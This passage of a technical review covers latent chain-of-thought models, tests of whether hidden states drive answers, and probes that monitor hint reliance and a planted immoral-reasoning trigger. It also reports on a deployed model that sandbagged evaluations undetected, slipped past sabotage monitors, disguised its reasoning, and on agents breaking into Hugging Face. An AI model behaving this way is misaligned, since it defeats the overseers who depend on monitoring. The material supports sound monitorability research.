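| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

A model that copied the option letter from another question's trace would score about 25% and change about 75% of its answers. Llama 2 and Falcon come very close to both figures. Written traces therefore have a strong effect on the answer, but this effect may come mostly from a last sentence such as "the answer is C". Accuracy is a poor measure of a swap's effect. Swapping continuous states in Llama 3 changed 17.9% of answers but left accuracy almost the same, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

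When Chang and colleagues transplanted complete sequences of states, only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% for written traces. They still conclude that the states transfer a "reasoning plan", because the effect was in the donor's direction 48.3% of the time, compared with 30% for written traces. If this is the share of cases that moved towards the donor's answer, 48.3% is about what chance would produce. The average log-probability of the original answer fell by 0.05, which would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.48.

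Aswal and colleagues found much stronger effects of content in GPT-2. They first ran a model on one question and recorded its internal vectors. They then ran it on a second question with a different answer, but restored the first question's vectors at the positions of the hidden states. To measure how far this brought back the original output, they calculated

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{first}}\,\|\,p_{\text{restored}})}{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{first}}\,\|\,p_{\text{second}})}$$

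where each $p$ is a distribution over answer tokens. A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative value means that the restored vectors made the output even less like the original. On GSM8K, restoring all the states in GPT-2 worked better than restoring the question's own positions, for both Coconut and CODI. In the Llama model, recovery remained high for CODI but was weak or negligible for Coconut. On ProsQA, it was close to zero in both.

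The Llama version of Coconut therefore resembles RoT and Haq's reading-comprehension model. It loses 21 points on GSM8K without its states, but transplanting them does little to transfer an answer.

Targeted edits also had larger effects on written traces than on Coconut's states. To make the models comply with harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues moved internal vectors along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Editing the written trace succeeded in 50% of cases with Llama 3 and 58% with Llama 2, while editing Coconut's states succeeded in 5% and 0%. With Qwen, the difference was small (11.9% against 9.6%). A written trace usually has far more than five tokens, so editing it probably changed many more positions than editing Coconut's states.

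Chang and colleagues moved one early state in the direction that most increased the correct answer's probability. This nearly tripled that probability on average and changed 24.1% of answers. But they chose the direction using the correct answer, and their table of results includes no random edit for comparison.

Aswal and colleagues removed the few directions in each state to which the answer loss was most sensitive, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions. On GSM8K, removing the sensitive directions lowered accuracy in every model, while removing random ones had no effect. On ProsQA, removing the sensitive directions was harmless, but amplifying them changed more answers than amplifying random ones in two of the GPT-2 models. They infer that use of the states is a matter of degree. The removal result on GSM8K is good evidence of use. The amplification result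 is weaker evidence because they multiplied parts of a state by up to 100, far beyond anything the model normally produces.

### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues describe Coconut's states as placeholders, while Chang and colleagues describe continuous states as faithful encodings of reasoning steps. Their swaps don't support such different conclusions, since Chang and colleagues' swaps changed fewer answers than any of Zhang and colleagues' did. Much of the disagreement arises because Chang and colleagues give more weight to targeted edits, and to how well the states match written steps, than to swaps.

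Differences in method can't fully explain the contrast with GPT-2 on GSM8K. Aswal and colleagues used the same procedure throughout and still found large effects on GSM8K and almost none on ProsQA. Changing the model from GPT-2 to Llama weakened the transfer of content in Coconut. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also found less sensitivity in stronger models with its procedure held fixed. Both the task and the model therefore matter. A larger model may work out more of a problem while it reads the question, which leaves less to be computed in the states.

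Zhang and colleagues' choice of tasks probably reduced the effect further. Their models learned to use continuous states on short logic puzzles, so we have little reason to expect the states to contain useful reasoning about law or medicine. The result shows that the ability did not transfer to MMLU, but it does not show that Coconut's states never contain reasoning.

They add that Coconut encourages shortcuts. After training on a version of MMLU in which 75% of the correct answers were option C, a Coconut model chose C in about 70% of its errors, compared with 30% after ordinary training. But this comparison doesn't include a model trained with written traces on the same biased data, which might have learned the same habit.

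### Truncated and altered written traces

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced two tests that researchers still use. In the first, they cut off a written trace after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. In the second, they had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue the trace from there. They mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks.

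In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. After an inserted mistake changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The reasoning clearly affected the answer. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because a model that relies on its reasoning may also notice a mistake and correct it.

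The complete trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of ARC science questions and on OpenBookQA, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. How much the answers depended on the trace had little to do with how much the trace raised accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, traces raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on them more than on any other task except AQuA. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces.

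*LIFT* (2025) expresses truncation as a difference in log-probability. If $z_{<i}$ is the trace before step $i$, the score for that step is

$$\log p(y\mid x,z)-\log p(y\mid x,z_{<i})$$

Truncation measures the combined effect of step $i$ and everything after it. *LIFT* uses it as a check on its other tests because an inserted error can make the following text unnatural. The score also suits models trained to increase answer likelihood, since it uses the same quantity.

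*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) applies a version of the inserted-error test to a navigation model. It reverses the direction in the trace's conclusion, for example from left to right, and keeps the rest plausible. The model's decisions became about as bad as when it received a fixed trace. The paper takes this as evidence that the model follows the reasoning instead of copying direction words. But a model that copied the word "left" from the conclusion would also make worse decisions. Placing the error earlier, so that the model had to work out the wrong direction itself, would distinguish the two explanations.

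### A written-trace model trained on answer likelihood

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, provide the most direct evidence on answer-only training. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to write traces that raise the log-probability of the reference answer. One version sees the question and the trace when it answers, much like single-sample JEPO. The other sees only the trace. Its marginal likelihood is

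$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid z)\,p(z\mid x)$$

If this model ignored $z$, it would give the same distribution of answers to every question, so ignoring $z$ is no longer an attractive solution.

Viteri and colleagues then deleted, replaced or cut off between 20% and 100% of each trace. The table's last column gives how many more points of accuracy the trace-only model lost, averaged over these changes.

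| Task | Before training (%) | Question and trace (%) | Trace only (%) | Extra loss of trace-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |

On the sums, both models lost about half of their correct answers when a fifth of the characters in the trace were replaced. So a model trained only on answers can come to depend on its written trace even when it can see the question, at least when it can't do the sum in one step. On ARC-Challenge, the model that could see the question was much less sensitive to damage to the trace. Lanham and colleagues had also found little dependence on the trace on that benchmark.

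Part of the difference comes from the comparison itself, because when the damage destroys the whole trace, one model still has the question and the other has nothing to work from. Random damage also doesn't show whether the answer depends on what the steps mean. Viteri and colleagues found that the traces helped other models predict the answers, including the much weaker GPT-2, so the traces are unlikely to be a code that only the original model can read.

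*Faithfulness as Information Flow* separates three requirements that help interpret this design. A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the question adds little once the trace is known, and necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. Hiding the question pushes the model towards traces that meet all three, but a trace that only states the answer can meet them too. Viteri and colleagues concede that their model could work out the answer while reading the question and write a justification afterwards.

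### What carries over to answer-only training

Coconut, CODI, RoT and DLR-SFT all learned from written solutions, but the confounds apply to any model, however it learned. So does the explanation of how training with the question in view can produce states that have no effect on the answer. If anything, answer-only training is more prone to this problem because it has no other loss to give the states useful content.

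These results don't establish how much a model's answers depend on hidden states trained only on answers. GPT-2 depended on its states on GSM8K after training on written steps, but continuous states trained only on answers gave no improvement there over answering directly. The weak effects in larger models don't show that answer-only states must have no effect, since GRAM learned its states from puzzles and solutions, and they clearly affect its output. Viteri and colleagues found dependence on written traces, which a pretrained model can already produce and read.

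### A test protocol for models trained with a bound

Models with an answer-conditioned posterior let a researcher compare the reasoning produced with and without access to the answer, which allows tests that Coconut and CODI do not. A useful protocol has three measurements, all on questions not in the training data.

The first quantity to report is the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior for each question. For sampled reasoning, the researcher estimates this by drawing $z$ from the posterior and averaging $\log q(z\mid x,y)-\log p(z\mid x)$. Per-question values matter because an average of 0.5 nats across questions could come from a modest shift on every question or a large shift on a few.

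The second measurement compares accuracy, or the probability of the reference answer, when the reasoning comes from the prior and when it comes from the posterior. The third swaps in different reasoning while keeping the same question. The table applies all three to versions of the two-trace model. In the "leaking" version, the trained posterior always writes a trace that just states the answer, which the prior would do one time in a thousand.

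| Model | KL | Answer probability, prior reasoning | Answer probability, posterior reasoning | After trace A / after trace B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.511 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| Inert | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.18 |
| Has learned to write B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| Original, leaking posterior | 6.9 | 0.18 | about 1 | 0.1 / 0.9 |

Two of these models have zero KL, and only the swap shows which of them uses its reasoning. The swap can't detect the leaking posterior, because the answer still depends on the trace. The high KL and the large gap between the two answer probabilities suggest a leak, but the researcher would have to read the traces to confirm it.

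For methods such as JEPO, which have no separate posterior, a researcher can compare the multi-sample bound with the single-sample one. With eight traces, the difference is 0.263 nats for the original model and zero for the inert one. The difference is also zero for a model that always writes the same trace, whether or not its answer depends on that trace, so this comparison doesn't replace the swap test.

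The swaps should use reasoning drawn from the prior, since that is the reasoning the model will have when it is used. As a control, states can be swapped in from a paraphrase of the same question. If that also changes the answer, the model is probably reacting to the disruption caused by the swap.

A deterministic model such as FLAIR produces only one sequence of states per input, so the donor states have to come from a different input. The best donor inputs differ from the original in a single fact. In the employee problem, changing the share of promotions from 30% to 20% changes the answer from 360 to 420. A researcher could give the model the original question with the states from the altered one. An answer of 420 would show that the model had followed the states, 360 would suggest that it had worked from the question, and any other number would point to the swap having disrupted its computation.

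## Reading and monitoring hidden reasoning, from laboratory models to deployed ones

To intervene on hidden reasoning, a researcher has to alter it and rerun the model. Reading it does not change the computation, so a developer can also do it while the model is in use.

There are three common ways to read a continuous state. The cheapest is to project it onto the vocabulary, a method known as the logit lens. The model's output layer, with matrix $W$, normally turns a final vector into token probabilities, and the reader applies it to the hidden state $z$ instead:

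$$p_{\text{lens}}(v\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wz)_v$$

Shen and colleagues used such a projection to find intermediate results in CODI's states. The projection needs no training, but a state may not correspond to any word.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, $\sigma(w^\top z+b)$, trained on the model's states. It detects a single property, such as whether the model relied on a hint, and training it requires examples labelled for that property.

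A decoder, such as the one SIM-CoT trains alongside its reasoning model, is a second language model that turns a state into text. Its output is the easiest to read and probably the easiest to over-interpret. Suppose a state in the employee problem contains only the numbers 600 and 30%. A decoder trained on worked solutions could still write 600×30/100=180, even if the reasoning model never computed 180, because it has learned how such solutions begin and can do the multiplication itself.

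A simple probe does less computation itself, but it can still pick up information that the model doesn't use. Aswal and colleagues' control model never fed its own states back, yet its readings looked like a search. Only an intervention can show that the answer depends on the information in a readout.

Monitoring has a lower standard. A monitor needs a signal that accompanies the behaviour of interest, including on new tasks, but the signal does not have to be part of the cause.

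### Detecting reliance on a hint

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared these readouts on models based on a one-billion-parameter Llama. One model answered directly, one wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in continuous states (CODI and the version of SIM-CoT built on it). The hint was a remark from the user suggesting an answer, which was always correct. A model counted as relying on the hint if adding the hint changed its answer to the suggested one.

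The released CODI model did not follow hints on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further until they used hints, after which CODI scored 94.5% with a hint and 54.4% without. The monitors had to detect reliance on the hint using only the run that included it.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher score to a random case of reliance than to a random case without it. Chance is 0.5. The monitors were trained on GSM8K and on ECQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, then tested on two new datasets, SVAMP and SIQA. The GSM8K and ECQA figures are the published scores on the new datasets minus the published changes.

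| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Probe at the answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps | Probe at the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer text only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Vocabulary projection | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
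| CODI | Probe at the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer text only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Vocabulary projection | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Trained decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Written steps help reveal reliance on GSM8K because they often contradict a borrowed answer. The final answer disagreed with the last calculation in 79% of cases of reliance and 4% of other cases. The comparable sign on ECQA is an answer that the reasoning never mentions, which appeared in 26% of cases of reliance and 7% of other cases. A model can write plausible support for several answers to an everyday question, so the text is weaker evidence of reliance there.

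Projecting the continuous states onto the vocabulary recovered most of this advantage on GSM8K. SIM-CoT's decoder, which is meant to make the states readable, barely improved on the answer text. On ECQA, it produced the same uninformative fragment, beginning "People", for every state.

The probe at the answer did best overall, but it is poor evidence about hidden reasoning because it worked just as well on the model that had none. It could also have succeeded just by estimating how hard each question is. Since the hint is always correct, a model relies on it exactly when it gets the question right with the hint and wrong without it. If the model nearly always follows hints, this depends almost entirely on whether it would get the question wrong without one. A monitor can then score well by estimating difficulty, without detecting any use of the hint.

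Ferreira and colleagues also gave the monitors only the reasoning. On GSM8K, probing continuous states worked better than reading their vocabulary projections, so the states contain some signal of their own.

They conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written. The results on familiar data support this, but the results on transfer to everyday questions support it less. In that transfer, the probe's score fell by 0.05 with written steps, 0.17 with CODI and 0.25 with SIM-CoT, which left SIM-CoT's probe near chance.

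### Detecting a planted behaviour

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) asked whether a probe could find harmful reasoning behind a harmless output. The model was a GPT-2 trained following Coconut's stages on 10,000 social situations. GPT-4o wrote a moral and an immoral line of reasoning for each situation. Ramjee added two special tokens to the prompts, one to elicit immoral reasoning and the other to let that reasoning affect the output.

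| Special tokens in the prompt | Reasoning during training | Moral outputs in tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | 94.2 |
| First only | Immoral | 91.7 |
| Second only | Moral | 93.8 |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4 |

Ramjee trained a probe on each of six continuous states to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with only the second. The model's outputs differ between these two groups. Ramjee then tested whether each probe could distinguish prompts with only the first token from prompts with neither, where the outputs are nearly the same. Accuracy fell with each later state, from 89.4% on the first to 58.3% on the sixth. Ramjee infers that the model plans harm early and then suppresses it, and recommends that monitors concentrate on early states.

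The probe may instead have detected only the presence of the first token, which separates the two groups in both the training pair and the test pair. Such a probe would also transfer well, and its accuracy would fall if traces of the token faded from one state to the next. A control model in which the first token had no effect on behaviour would help to distinguish the two explanations.

An accuracy of 89.4% on a balanced set would also be too low for monitoring a rare behaviour. If one run in a thousand involved harmful reasoning, and the probe was equally accurate on runs with and without it, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

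CODI, SIM-CoT and Ramjee's model all learned from written reasoning. It is still unknown how well these readouts work on states trained from answers alone. Such training does less to make the states resemble the steps a person would write, so decoders trained on worked solutions may work poorly on them.

### Ouro and the path to the answer

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro reasons between tokens, by passing each token through the same stack of layers up to four times, instead of in extra positions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained the models on 7.7 trillion tokens and report that the two match ordinary Transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

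After each pass, a small gate outputs a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The probability of stopping at pass $t$ is then

$$p(t\mid x)=\lambda_t\prod_{j<t}(1-\lambda_j)$$

with the last pass taking whatever probability remains. If the first three gates output 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the four passes get 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. In use, the model stops when the running total reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would stop it after the second pass and a threshold of 0.7 after the third.

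Training has to prevent the gate from always choosing the fourth pass. Later passes usually predict better, so the gate favours them, which gives them more training and makes them better still. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a reward for uncertainty about when to stop. If $\ell^{(t)}$ is the next-token loss after pass $t$ and $H$ is the entropy of the gate's distribution, the loss for one token is

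$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t=1}^{4}p(t\mid x)\,\ell^{(t)}-\beta\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The negative entropy equals the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the four passes, minus the constant $\log 4$. With $\beta=1$, the loss is therefore a negative ELBO, up to that constant. But the only hidden variable is the number of passes, so the bound doesn't cover the content of the states. The gate sets that number without access to the next token, so there is no answer-conditioned posterior.

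In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train the gate to continue when another pass reduces the loss. With their published constants, the target probability of continuing is about 0.99 if the pass reduced the loss by 0.1 nats and 0.44 if it did not reduce it, so the signal to stop is much weaker than the signal to continue.

Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's reasoning is faithful because the sequence of states is the causal path to the answer. Each state is computed from the one before it, and the last one determines the output. Text decoded from an earlier state is only a reading of that state, but they consider it a faithful snapshot of what the model represents at that point because training applies the next-token loss after every pass.

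The argument is correct about the path, but it applies equally to the layers of any network. It doesn't show that the states form meaningful steps or that the decoded text captures the part of each state that the next pass uses. The version of Ouro fine-tuned for reasoning also writes long traces, and later tokens depend on that text as well as on the loops.

Zhu and colleagues rely on observations because, they say, "we cannot manipulate the latent reasoning process". They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter model 1,000 pairs of Quora questions and asked whether the questions in each pair meant the same thing. Probes could predict the answer after a given pass from states within that pass, but not reliably from the state at the end of the previous pass. The answers after the second and third passes agreed on 55.1% of pairs, and those after the second and fourth on 36.1%. By contrast, a probe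 on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning, predicted its eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.99, which Zhu and colleagues take to mean that the reasoning hardly affected the answer.

These readings show that later passes change the output, but the agreement is oddly low, since two series of coin flips would agree on half of the pairs. A general shift from yes to no, or the reverse, could explain this. If the model said yes to 80% of pairs after the second pass and to 20% after the fourth, the answers would agree on only 32% of pairs even if they had nothing to do with the questions. A change in the answer also doesn't show that the model reached the new one by reasoning.

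It is unclear why an intervention was impossible. Ouro's weights are public, so a researcher could record the state after one pass on one question and insert it into a run on another question, much as Aswal and colleagues did with Coconut and CODI.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

Developers of deployed models mostly monitor written traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains why this can work. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes a token. A longer chain of reasoning has to use the text as working memory, where a monitor can read it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the trace can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, but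 warned that this might not last.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

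The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial". Monitorability was also significantly lower at most output lengths for monitors that could see the full context, including the model's actions and reasoning.

Controllability is a model's ability to deliberately change its own written reasoning. Low controllability is desirable because it suggests that a model would have trouble disguising its reasoning. According to the system card, Astra succeeded in controlling 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this for 16.1% of such traces, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking for only 1.7%.

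OpenAI gives several reasons the situation is less dangerous than it might sound. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

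The second reason is somewhat circular if the monitors that raise the flags rely on the trace, because a less monitorable model would receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Reports of recurrent depth

The news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used this method in part of the model's architecture, so the written trace omits some of the reasoning. This would weaken the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, since each extra pass allows more sequential steps before the next token.

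OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but according to Gizmodo he did not deny that Astra uses the method. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats the architecture as a rumour. On December 5, draganover (2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

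Pachocki's figure matters more for monitoring than whether Astra reuses its layers, because an ordinary model with twice as many layers could do about as many unwritten steps as one that runs through its layers twice. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write down long chains of reasoning. But outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI hasn't published either model's architecture.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded to the first report by writing that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Gizmodo). Greenblatt understood that the amount of looping was probably limited, but worried more that developers would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely in internal states. Greenblatt added that the outside investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had relied heavily on the agents' written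 reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report losses of monitorability.

No public source appears to link Astra to variational training. Recurrent depth doesn't imply variational training, because a model with a fixed number of passes can learn from the ordinary next-token loss. Even in Ouro, the lower bound concerns only when to stop looping. The experiments with FLAIR, GRAM and similar models are therefore not evidence about how Astra works, and Astra's lower monitorability is not evidence about the effects of training with an ELBO.

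### Causes of the decline

OpenAI's explanation for the decline emphasises capability. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, concedes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" and gives three causes. Reasoning increasingly mixes with communication and tool use, which developers have to supervise, so it is harder to keep that supervision from influencing the reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing their reasoning out. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, likewise attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to its architecture or direct training pressure on its traces.

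In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes improve performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

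This is compatible with Korbak's statement, because an architecture can affect monitorability in general without having caused Astra's decline. But it makes architecture a plausible contributor, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of Astra with and without looping. In March 2026, OpenAI found that controllability fell with more reinforcement learning, whereas Korbak said that controllability rose over the course of Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models.

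The link to perplexity fits the earlier analysis of posterior collapse, since a stronger base model can answer more questions directly and its trace contributes less to its answers. draganover collects evidence of a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and ability without written reasoning, and asks all leading companies to publish this relationship for their models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar trend in its own testing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI had also tested Astra before its release and found it better at mathematics without written reasoning than earlier GPT models, but warned that some test questions might have been in the training data.

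Developers have begun to add other methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with four layers: activation probes, a model that reviews behaviour, automated investigations and a human response. In the laboratory, some of Ferreira and colleagues' probes lost much of their accuracy when the questions changed, which suggests that activation probes need regular testing on new kinds of task.

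Models can also be trained to write more informative traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards a trace for the information it gives about the model's output. The ELBO contains no such reward, because the corresponding information term cancels in Altabaa and Lafferty's formula. Bakker and Anwar's reward needs neither labels nor a monitor, so the model isn't trained against the system that will later monitor it. They tested it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. However, a trace that merely stated the answer would also earn this reward.
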